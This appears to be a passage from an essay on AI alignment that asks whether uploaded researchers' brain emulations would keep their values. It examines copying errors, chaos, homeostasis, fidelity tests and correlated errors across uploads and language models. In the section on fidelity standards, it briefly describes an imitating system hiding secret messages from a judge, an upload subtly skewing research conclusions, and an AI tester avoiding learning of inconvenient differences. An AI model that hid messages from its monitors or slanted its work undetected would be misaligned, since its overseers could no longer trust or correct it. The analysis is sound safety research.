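The other assumption, that effects simply add, fails too. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate rises exponentially with its excitability, and that the errors in excitability follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. The average firing rate then changes by a factor of

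exp(s²/2)

which for s = 0.1 is about 1.005. The errors in excitability cancel perfectly, yet the neurons fire 0.5% too often on average. Half a percent is small, but more neurons will not average it away. Unbiased errors in the parts can therefore produce a biased brain.

Independent errors can also disrupt a system whose settings have to suit one another. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* examined a model of the crustacean stomach circuit. Many combinations of settings produced the circuit's normal rhythm, but when the researchers picked each setting separately from the values it took in working versions, the resulting circuits rarely did.

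The working values covered a wide range, so these were large changes, and the result doesn't show that small random errors would break a circuit. But it is a reason not to fill gaps in a scan with typical values. If a synapse has an unusual receptor, another unusual feature nearby may compensate for it, and replacing only one of them with the average would upset the balance.

### Chaos and character

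Feedback between neurons can also make a small error grow. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the cortex of living rats and found that one extra spike (the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) caused about 28 more in the neurons that receive its signal. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire in awake mice and watched 100 to 300 neighbours. Within about an eighth of a second, roughly 15% of the neighbours were firing more than before and fewer than 1% were firing less. The effect was soon no longer detectable.

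In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) followed this process in a detailed simulation of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex. They saved the state of the whole circuit and ran it forward twice, with different random noise each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in runs that had nothing in common. When the researchers removed the noise and instead added one spike to one neuron in one run, the two runs still ended up completely different.

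*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching a brain's detailed activity after about a second. This seems to rule out uploading, since it would mean that no upload would think what the original would have thought.

An emulation's spikes would soon diverge from those of the original brain, but the original brain's own activity would also have taken a different course within a second or so if a few molecules had started the morning in slightly different places. It would still have belonged to the same person with the same loyalties. Character must therefore lie in how a person tends to think and act over many occasions, not in an exact sequence of spikes. An upload could share those tendencies without ever having the same thought at the same moment.

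AI Impacts compares the brain to the weather, which nobody can predict in detail more than about ten days ahead, although averages from past years remain useful. The comparison also applies to copying errors. An extra spike changes the brain's present state but not the rules by which one state leads to the next, just as a gust of wind today may change which days are wet next month but not the climate. The wrong number of receptors at every synapse permanently changes those rules, just as a slightly brighter sun changes the climate. Most copying errors would be of this second kind, so the experiments with single spikes provide little evidence about whether an upload would keep its values.

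In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, noise at every synapse left the circuit's response largely intact, but a change that affected all the synapses at once disrupted it. When the circuit received the signals that a rat's brain gets from its whiskers, the overall response was almost identical from run to run despite the chaos, and a few neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond each time. The researchers then varied the calcium around the cells, which changes how readily synapses throughout the circuit release their chemicals. The circuit normally sits just below a tipping point. With more calcium, it switched abruptly to bursts in which the whole population fired together or not at all, and its responses to different inputs became hard to tell apart.

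The simulated patch of cortex had no living brain around it to restore the balance. The result is evidence that a uniform error can have a disproportionately large effect, but it is not evidence that a real brain would often reach such a tipping point.

AI Impacts also worries that a person's tendencies might themselves be unstable. Its companion review, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at almost every scale of the nervous system, sometimes with rapid switches between them. The part of a rabbit's brain that receives smells is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular pattern when the animal smells something it has learned, with a different pattern for each smell. A tiny disturbance might be enough to make a system like this settle into one pattern instead of another. If chaos also carried disturbances from molecules up to behaviour, modellers could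 not safely stop at any level of detail, and AI Impacts suggests that it would then be impossible to emulate a particular brain's future behaviour.

That is right if emulation means predicting what someone will do next. But the plan for uploaded researchers only requires uploads to have the same judgement and values as the original people. A trivial event can also push a biological researcher into a depression. An upload would be worse off if copying errors made bad states easier to enter or harder to leave, which errors in the emulation's rules could do.

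### How neurons compensate

Neurons also have ways of correcting themselves. Their proteins constantly wear out and get replaced, and learning keeps changing their connections, so without regulation, which biologists call homeostasis, their activity would die away or run out of control. One form of homeostasis, synaptic scaling, multiplies the strength of all of a neuron's synapses by the same factor until the neuron is about as active as before. This preserves the synapses' relative strengths and seems well suited to correcting a uniform error.

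The remedy can correct large errors. Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues added baclofen, a drug that weakens synaptic signals, to networks of neurons grown in dishes (*Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks*, 2015). Firing fell to 1.2% of its normal rate. With the drug still present, it recovered to 57% after one day and 103% after two. A competent upload process would be unlikely to introduce a uniform error that large.

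Although the network's average rate recovered, only 11% of its neurons returned to their own earlier rates, compared with 23% that kept the same rate over two days without the drug. The compensation also changed how the network processed signals, because it weakened the synapses' tendency to respond more strongly to rapid bursts. That tendency helps them distinguish one pattern of input from another.

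Results from living animals are also mixed. When researchers closed one eye of young rats, activity in the matching part of the visual cortex dropped and then returned to its earlier level, according to the review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) found that only some excitatory neurons recovered in adult mice that had lost an eye, and inhibitory neurons did not.

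The best evidence on behaviour comes from fly larvae. In *Behavioral resilience via dynamic circuit firing homeostasis*, Hoagland, Schultz and colleagues (2025) weakened the connections between the larvae's nerves and muscles in four ways. The larvae still crawled at normal speed with strides of normal length, because the nerves' bursts of activity lasted almost twice as long. The researchers found a loss only when they measured agility: the larvae bent their bodies slightly less, and most of the altered groups made slightly smaller turns.

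Brains don't correct some errors. *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance* describes neurons in the fly's memory centre that become overactive when they lose all inhibition. These neurons are just as overactive after a lifetime without inhibition as after a day.

Homeostasis can even preserve an error. A thermostat set to the wrong temperature will hold a house at that temperature, and neurons have something like a target firing rate. In *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*, Styr, Gonen and colleagues (2019) gave cultured neurons a drug that blocks an enzyme in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Firing fell by more than half and stayed low for the two days of the experiment. When the researchers then pushed activity up or down by other means, the neurons returned to the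 new, lower rate. If modellers got this target wrong in an upload, its neurons would undo any later attempt to correct their firing from outside.

The neurons that release serotonin carry receptors, called autoreceptors, that detect it and slow the neurons down when there is too much. In *5-HT1A autoreceptor levels determine vulnerability to stress and response to antidepressants*, Richardson-Jones, Craige and colleagues (2010) changed the number of these receptors in mice. The animals' baseline serotonin stayed the same, but they responded differently to stress and differed in how readily they gave up in a test of despair. An engineer who checked only an upload's serotonin level would therefore miss this kind of error in its autoreceptors.

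Homeostasis is a good reason to expect that many uniform errors in synaptic strength would do less harm than their simple sum suggests. It is a weaker reason to expect the emulation to have the right values, because it mostly stabilizes brain activity, and people with equally active brains can have very different values.

Many of these defences work through lasting changes to synapses, so davidad's upload without memory would probably lack them. Its lack of memory would prevent drift, but also recovery from the scan. If the modellers did get homeostasis right, an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed would complete two days of settling in about 17 seconds.

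### Two standards of fidelity

How close a copy has to be therefore depends on what one compares. Yudkowsky hoped for a local standard, under which an AI would compare simulated neurons and synapses with real ones, up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small vertical blocks of cortex), without running a whole person or needing a theory of character. In a comment on the same piece, Paul Christiano instead proposed a behavioural standard, under which a copy is adequate if a judge struggles to tell it from the real system by its inputs and outputs. Ideally, the judge would be as capable as the modeller, who would do everything possible to fool it. Engineers already train image generators in a similar way, with one network making pictures and another trying to spot the fakes.

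Testing each part of an emulated brain separately can miss small errors that add up. Yudkowsky (2016), replying to Christiano, imagined an AI whose tests on columns fail to detect small differences between neurons that together give the upload an 80% chance of schizophrenia. He still thought it quite possible that the whole simulation would be faithful if a reasonably intelligent tester could find no expected difference in how the columns behave.

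Pooling measurements makes a small bias much easier to detect. With a spread of 10%, a bias of 1% can't be detected at any single synapse, but the average over 2,500 independently measured synapses has a standard error of only 0.2%, so the same bias is clear. A bias large enough to matter should therefore be fairly easy to find if testers think to measure the right quantity and their instruments don't share the bias. Either condition could fail. Someone who compares serotonin levels will not notice a change in autoreceptors, and if the same microscope is used to build the model and to check it, both sets of measurements will be wrong by the same amount.

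Christiano's standard deals better with chaos, because the judge checks only whether the copy does the kind of thing the original would do. It also catches any fault that shows in behaviour, whatever the cause. Christiano thought a powerful judge would probably find the differences that matter. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* gives one reason for this optimism, in a scheme where an AI imitates a person's decisions. The person would almost never do something catastrophic, so a judge that can recognise a catastrophe can treat one as a sign of the imitation, which would make the worst faults the easiest to detect.

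That reasoning doesn't cover harm that nobody recognises in time. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a system that learns to produce photographs of cat drawings as a person would, but hides secret messages in them. A judge who can't detect the messages will accept the photographs. An upload might similarly write excellent research papers with a slight, consistent preference for conclusions that the original person would have rejected.

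Rare faults are also hard to detect. If a fault appeared in one conversation in 100,000, a judge would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. And with the original person dead, the judge could compare the emulation only with earlier recordings.

Yudkowsky called the approach promising but listed two other ways it could fail. First, an AI required to know of no differences between the copy and the brain might, in effect, avoid learning about inconvenient ones. Second, an equally capable judge might always be able to tell the copy from the brain, especially if the copy took enough shortcuts to run at a useful speed. Every upload would then fail, even the good ones, so the test couldn't help choose between them. He thought this second problem could be fixed, though perhaps not easily.

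Christiano also suggested giving the judge measurements from inside the simulated brain, although he doubted that they would help much. They seem more useful than he thought. The mice with altered autoreceptors behaved differently despite a normal serotonin level, while the larvae with weakened nerves crawled almost normally. A judge who could see both behaviour and internal measurements would have had a better chance of detecting the fault in either animal.

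Both standards require a judgement about what is worth preserving. Requiring a copy to keep only the brain's function doesn't remove that judgement, because, as Yudkowsky points out, "function" already contains one. If the brain's function were to compute whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even, a single missing activation would ruin the copy. Nobody minds that error because nobody wants a brain for that purpose. Someone has to decide to preserve honesty rather than the odd-or-even total, and some cases in between are harder. An upload might be slightly more cautious than the original, or free of a lifelong depression that had shaped the original's view of the world.

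Yudkowsky hoped that a strict standard could make most of these decisions unnecessary. If the copy has to match the brain's neurons and synapses very closely, without systematic bias, it will probably preserve what people care about along with a great deal that they don't, so nobody has to list what matters. But a stricter standard takes more computing power. A simulation that followed every particle would satisfy almost anyone but run far too slowly to be useful, so the modellers would have to leave things out, and they would need some idea of what matters to decide what to omit.

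## Whether different uploads would go wrong in the same direction

Fifty uploads can argue with or outvote whichever of them has drifted furthest, but only if they have not all drifted in the same direction. How similar their errors would be depends on what the uploads have in common.

### What uploads would share

A project would probably use the same kind of microscope, the same rule for guessing receptors and the same simulated body for everyone. The slight skew in serotonin that Yudkowsky imagined would then affect every upload, because the mistake would be in the shared software. The error would not cancel out across the synapses of one brain or across fifty brains.

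Copies of one person would have much more in common. Scanning destroys the brain, so a project gets only one scan of each person, and every copy of the finished upload starts with the same copying errors. A thousand copies of a good researcher could do a thousand times as much work, and they might catch one another's careless mistakes. But if the upload process made the researcher slightly callous, every copy would start out that way. Different experiences would make the copies less alike over time, though pressures that act on every running upload could also push them all in the same direction.

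The project would also choose its people by similar criteria, looking for able, trustworthy researchers who know the alignment literature and are willing to have their brains sliced. Such people have read the same papers and often know one another. If the project selected for skill in philosophy, its team would probably include a much larger share of atheists than the general public does. Even without copying errors, the uploads would keep whatever outlook these people shared, and if that outlook were mistaken, the team would be unlikely to notice. Choosing different people would not remove biases that nearly all humans share, such as overconfidence.

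There is also reason to expect uploads to go wrong in different ways, since they would come from different people's brains and each scan would have its own torn sections and wrongly traced neurons. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with one another, because humans aren't. The post treats this as a problem for a society that contains uploads, but these differences would be useful to anyone who wants uploads to check each other's work.

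A project could create further differences on purpose by having two laboratories use different microscopes and modelling software. The laboratories could also build separate models from one set of stored images, which is the only way to make several attempts at copying the same brain.

### One fault, different changes

A fault that affects everyone need not change everyone's values equally, as the uneven effects of citalopram suggest. Filling gaps in a scan with typical measurements could push people in opposite directions. Suppose this moves each upload a fifth of the way from the original towards the average person. Unusually patient people would become less patient, and unusually impatient people would become more patient. Across a random sample of the public, these errors would average about zero, even though the same fault caused them all.

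But the project would select the people it uploads. If it chose people two standard deviations more honest than average, each upload would end up 0.4 standard deviations less honest than the original. These errors would cancel out in a random sample. They add up when everyone is chosen by the same criterion, and this happens for exactly the traits that the project thought important enough to select for.

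These uploads would still be 1.6 standard deviations more honest than the average person, so this fault would make them more ordinary rather than monstrous. That is reassuring only if typical parts add up to a typical person, and they may not if the parts of a brain have to suit one another.

### What a hundred uploads are worth

The cost of a common cause is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that each upload's error on some value, such as its willingness to take risks, is the sum of a part C that all the uploads share and a part Uᵢ of its own:

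Eᵢ = C + Uᵢ

Before anyone runs the upload process, nobody knows whether its mistakes will make uploads too bold or too cautious, so C is random with an average of zero. Once the project settles on a process, C is a fixed bias that all uploads share. Let s² be the variance of one upload's error (the square of its typical size), and let r be the fraction of that variance that comes from C. If C and the individual parts are independent, r is also the correlation between the errors of any two uploads.

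Averaging n uploads leaves C unchanged and divides the variance of the individual parts by n. The variance of the average error is therefore

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula also follows from the correlation without splitting up the errors. The variance of the sum of n errors is the total of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging the errors divides this total by n².

If the errors of n uploads have a correlation of r between each pair, the uploads are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred uploads are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 5. No number of uploads is worth more than 1/r independent ones.

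| Correlation r | 10 uploads are worth | 100 uploads are worth | The most any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even at a correlation of 0.05, a team of a hundred uploads is equivalent to only about 17 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, it is equivalent to 4.8. That team is still useful, since averaging its answers typically leaves an error a little under half the size of one upload's. But anyone who expected a hundred uploads to reduce the error tenfold would be badly overconfident.

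A group that includes copies of the same person is equivalent to even fewer independent uploads. Suppose that 20% of the variance comes from the upload process, 70% from the particular person and scan, and 10% from chance events after the upload starts running. A hundred different people are again equivalent to about 4.8 independent uploads. With twenty copies each of five people, the variance of the group's average is 0.2 + 0.7/5 + 0.1/100, or 0.341, times that of a single upload, so the group is equivalent to only 2.9.

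A second upload process would help much more than extra uploads. If half of the hundred people went through a second process whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the shared variance would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the team would be worth about 9.3 independent uploads. Adding more people to a single process could never achieve that. These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on whether the mistakes really are unrelated.

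### Errors in many dimensions

Values have many parts, so one number can't describe an error in them. Suppose we describe a person's values with d numbers, one for honesty, one for attitude to risk and so on. The original's values are then a vector in d dimensions, and a copying error is another vector that the upload process adds to it. The cosine of the angle between the errors in two uploads measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

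If errors are independent and equally likely to point in any direction, two of them will usually be nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. If we take the direction of one error as an axis and scale the other to length 1, the squares of the second error's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine of the angle between the two errors is the coordinate along that axis, so its typical size is 1/√d. With a hundred dimensions this is 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 or 96 degrees.

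Two independently misaligned uploads would therefore be unlikely to want the same wrong thing. In one dimension, their errors would point the same way half the time, but in a hundred dimensions there is only about one chance in a thousand that the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.3. Such uploads would mostly have the original values in common. If each error were half as long as the arrow for the original values, the error in the average of 25 uploads would be only a tenth as long as that arrow. For uploads of different people, though, "the original values" can only mean the values those people shared to begin with.

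Real errors would probably favor some directions over others. If most faults in the process made an upload more or less cautious, empathetic or calm, the errors would effectively vary along three dimensions, and the typical cosine between two uploads' errors would be about 0.58.

In many dimensions, a shared error can also be hard to see without comparing many uploads. For errors of the same length, the correlation r in the formula is the average cosine between two of them. With r = 0.2, the typical angle is about 78 degrees, and in a hundred dimensions chance alone would often produce a cosine not much smaller. An inspector who compared only two uploads might therefore conclude that their errors were practically unrelated. Yet averaging a hundred such uploads would leave an error 46% as long as one upload's error, and nearly all of that would be the part they shared.

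### Votes and juries

A team often has to choose between options, which it cannot do simply by averaging its members' values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) notes that a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could eliminate effectively random changes in values. The mathematical basis for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. If the voters' mistakes are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

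If eleven uploads are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, at least six of them will be wrong on only about 1.2% of questions. A majority vote is therefore much more reliable than any one upload.

Now suppose that all the uploads get the same one question in ten wrong, perhaps because those questions touch on a value that the upload process distorted. To be right 80% of the time overall, each upload must answer about 89% of the other questions correctly. The majority is almost always right on those other questions, but the team still gets about 10% of all questions wrong, and expanding it to a thousand uploads would not help.

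Unanimity would be a particularly bad guide in this example. All eleven uploads give the right answer to about 25% of questions and the wrong answer to 10%, so 29% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, although any one upload is wrong only 20% of the time. The example is extreme, because real questions mislead people to varying degrees, but it shows that agreement can be weaker evidence than a single opinion.

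Keeping the uploads apart wouldn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noise and heat. For uploads, the upload process would be another common cause.

One way to rescue the theorem is to require independence only after taking all these common causes into account. But the voters must then be right more often than not whatever the common causes are, even when the evidence is misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these two requirements are almost impossible to justify together. A more realistic version only requires voters to be competent more often than incompetent. Larger groups then still do better, but even huge ones remain fallible.

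*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews proofs about groups whose voters are correlated and extends them to many voting rules. A large enough group can still find the truth if the average covariance between its voters becomes small as the group grows. This can happen in a society where each person talks to only a few others, but not if one upload process gives every pair of uploads the same positive correlation. Pivato also describes Franz Dietrich and Christian List's proof that a group of voters who all rely on the same few unreliable sources can't be more reliable than those sources, however large the group is.

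For uploads with a common fault, it is possible to calculate how much error must remain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this for language models. In its model, each voter has a hidden score that is partly shared with the others, and errs when the score crosses a threshold. If each voter is right with probability α and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, an unlimited number of voters still err with probability

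Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. With voters who are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 3% when ρ is 0.2 and about 12% when ρ is 0.5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by applying the variance formula to votes.

Voting rules can at least stop copies from dominating a team. Pivato mentions an argument by Guillermo Owen that when voters fall into groups with correlated opinions, a two-stage vote can be more reliable than a direct one. If a team had a hundred copies of one researcher and one upload each of ten others, the copies would win every direct vote. It would make more sense for the copies to settle on one vote among themselves first.

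### Programs that failed together

Nobody can yet measure the correlation between human uploads. The nearest experiments concern other things that people built separately and hoped would fail separately.

Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

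Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the published statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

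About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Debugging and testing may also catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, testing uploads before use could make each one more accurate but leave the remaining errors more correlated.

The same misunderstanding did not always cause the same failures. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. Two other programs did not handle one way in which three points can lie on a straight line. One failed on 231 tests as a result and the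 other on 37, all of which were among the 231. The effect of a fault depended on the rest of the program, and the effect of an error in an uploaded mind might similarly depend on the rest of the brain.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The main result has held up well. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with AI systems that write software. They made 69 attempts with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points instead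 of the smallest circle that contains them. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at overruling a program like that, but it did much less about the mistakes that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

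These programs are more like upload processes than uploads. If separate teams wrote emulation software from the same neuroscience textbooks, their methods would probably share some mistakes. Using a second process would then help less than the earlier calculation suggests, though it would probably still be worthwhile. The experiments are weaker evidence about values, because the programs' task has a definite right answer and the programs have no character that a fault could interact with.

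### Digital twins

"Digital twins" are a closer parallel to putting many people through one process. They are language models that researchers instruct to answer as particular people would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which produced 164 measures of attitudes and behaviour.

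The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.15 for twins given demographic information alone. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 measures. They were closer to the answers the same language model gave with no personal information than to those of the people the twins were supposed to imitate.

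The twins shared much of their error. They trusted other people more than their originals did, worried less about hiring algorithms and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They also gave well-informed answers to questions that real people often got wrong. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculated that this made it about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Making thousands more twins would not improve it, just as averaging a million uploads whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is no more accurate than averaging five independent ones.

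The distortion varied from person to person, however. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Trying other language models and settings helped only a little, and the best correlation the researchers reached was 0.23.

The study is fairly direct evidence about uploads made by training a network to imitate someone. It is much less relevant to emulations, because a twin's behaviour comes mostly from the language model, whereas an emulation's would come mostly from the structure of the person's own brain. It would still be relevant wherever the modellers had to fill gaps with typical values. Emulations with many gaps filled this way might resemble one another more than their originals did, as the twins do.

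### Language models that make the same mistakes

Even language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

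That last finding matters for a project to upload only the best people. Very able people make few mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes tend to be on questions that almost everyone gets wrong. A team of experts may therefore be more accurate than a mixed group but have more correlated errors. The team would usually still be the better choice, but agreement among its members would be weaker evidence that they are right than their reputations suggest.

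Agreement on a wrong answer can come from one very tempting option rather than a common defect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting gives no way to identify which one.

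Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured the effective number of independent voters in a panel of nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority opinion of a hundred people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent voters. Adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

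If the models had kept their individual accuracy but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the pairs. The actual majority was right on 72%, barely more than the best single model. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, though independence would have made such errors almost impossible. Split verdicts were wrong 37% of the time, so unanimity was still better evidence here than in the example with eleven uploads.

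Errors were correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (about 0.39 on average) as between models from the same company (about 0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. The models also tended to see contradictions where most people did not, so part of the shared error may have been a different understanding of the word "contradiction".

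*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Such estimates depend on how researchers measure agreement. This one counts all agreement, including agreement on right answers, so five perfect judges would count as only one. It therefore probably overstates how correlated the models' errors are.

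Models of the same kind are also a rough parallel to copies of one person. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Exact copies of an upload would start with even less variety than these programs, because each program was at least a new attempt at the problem.

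None of this shows that uploaded people would be as alike as language models, which learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Kohli also estimated that ten people judging the same kinds of sentences were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, depending on the set of sentences. That implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, far below those of the models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it reflects how hard or ambiguous the sentences were and would miss any extra similarity between people with the same training.

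Judging sentences is very different from deciding what to do about advanced AI, and nobody knows whether the correlations would be similar. If they were, even an unlimited number of ordinary people would count as only about six to twelve independent judges. Researchers who had studied the same subject and gone through the same upload process would probably count as fewer.

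## How an upload's values could change while it runs

Even an upload with no copying errors would change over time, because people do. Forethought lists four common causes of change in human values: bodily conditions such as hunger, growing older, social pressure, and new facts or arguments. Changing in response to these probably helped our ancestors survive and have children. A perfect upload would keep all of these responses while living in circumstances that no human has experienced.

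### A very long working life

Learning alone could change what an upload wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Forethought argues that new experiences could occasionally shift values of this kind. A mind that stored its goals separately from its knowledge could learn any number of facts without changing those goals.

Goals also depend on concepts. An alignment researcher who wants people to stay in control of their own lives relies on some idea of what a person is and what control means. After decades as software that others can copy or pause, the researcher might understand both differently. The goal would then have changed, even though the researcher never decided to give it up.

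Uploads would have far more time for such changes than anyone has had before. An upload running at 100 times normal speed would live through 100 subjective years in one calendar year. Its operators could spare it the biological decay of old age, but not the effects of so much experience. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by uploads, doubts that any upload would remain useful indefinitely. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he suggests a typical speed of 1,000 times normal and a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, or about five calendar weeks.

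### Isolation

A fast upload would find it hard to stay in touch with anyone outside. If a friend took one minute to answer a question, an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience the wait as almost a week.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is confident that a typical upload would keep caring about its original at least a little, though he makes an exception for an upload that runs 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. He suspects that any closer agreement with the original would fade unless someone acted to prevent it, since the upload would have to keep studying the original to know exactly what they wanted. If scanning had destroyed the original's brain, the upload would have only records to study.

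In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado expects almost every upload to go insane. He argues that human minds are already badly suited to desks, indoor life and modern food, and blames this for much present-day mental illness. Life without a body would be a much bigger change. Designers might remember to simulate sunlight and exercise, but they could miss thousands of factors for every one they thought of.

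Designers would very likely miss some things, but the omissions wouldn't necessarily drive an upload mad. Most people who live in submarines and prisons don't lose their minds. As with copying errors, subtler changes are the greater danger. An upload that was slightly lonely or bored for fifty years might become a little too willing to gamble on a plan that would end the project.

The longest ground experiment of this kind was Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. According to *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, they were aged 27 to 38, had trained together, and had careers and education similar to those of astronauts. *During the Long Way to Mars* adds that the organisers considered mental and physical health when choosing them, and delayed their communications as a real flight to Mars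 would.

All six men completed the 520-day mission without major health problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a report on a similar experiment. An earlier 105-day trial had not changed the volunteers' reported stress, stress hormones or sleep. In the 520-day mission, the men's blood sugar began to rise around the end of the first year, partly because they used their muscles too little. The 105-day trial would have been too short to show that change, and a 520-day mission would be too short to show a change in values that took five years to appear.

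The result is mildly reassuring about sanity, but the crew were six carefully chosen men who had human company and knew when the mission would end. An upload running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience the length of their mission in 75 minutes. Winters at Antarctic stations, the other common comparison, are shorter than the mission.

### Living among copies

Many of an upload's companions might be other uploads, including copies of itself. Copies start with identical values, but Forethought points out that many human goals refer to the person who has them. Two copies who each want their own happiness, or who want the same job, have conflicting interests from the start.

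The values of an upload's copies would diverge as the copies had different experiences. Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that this would be hard to prevent. Copies assigned to different tasks would adapt to them, their values might change along with their skills, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies back into one mind. Keeping every copy the same would mean giving up much of what they had learned.

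Other pressures could make copies more alike. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an upload, A, that cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. If A cares equally about both, it will want them to care about each other, so it has a reason to alter their values in advance. *The Age of Em* suggests that uploads could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might help a research team work together, but its members would find it harder to develop unpopular opinions in private.

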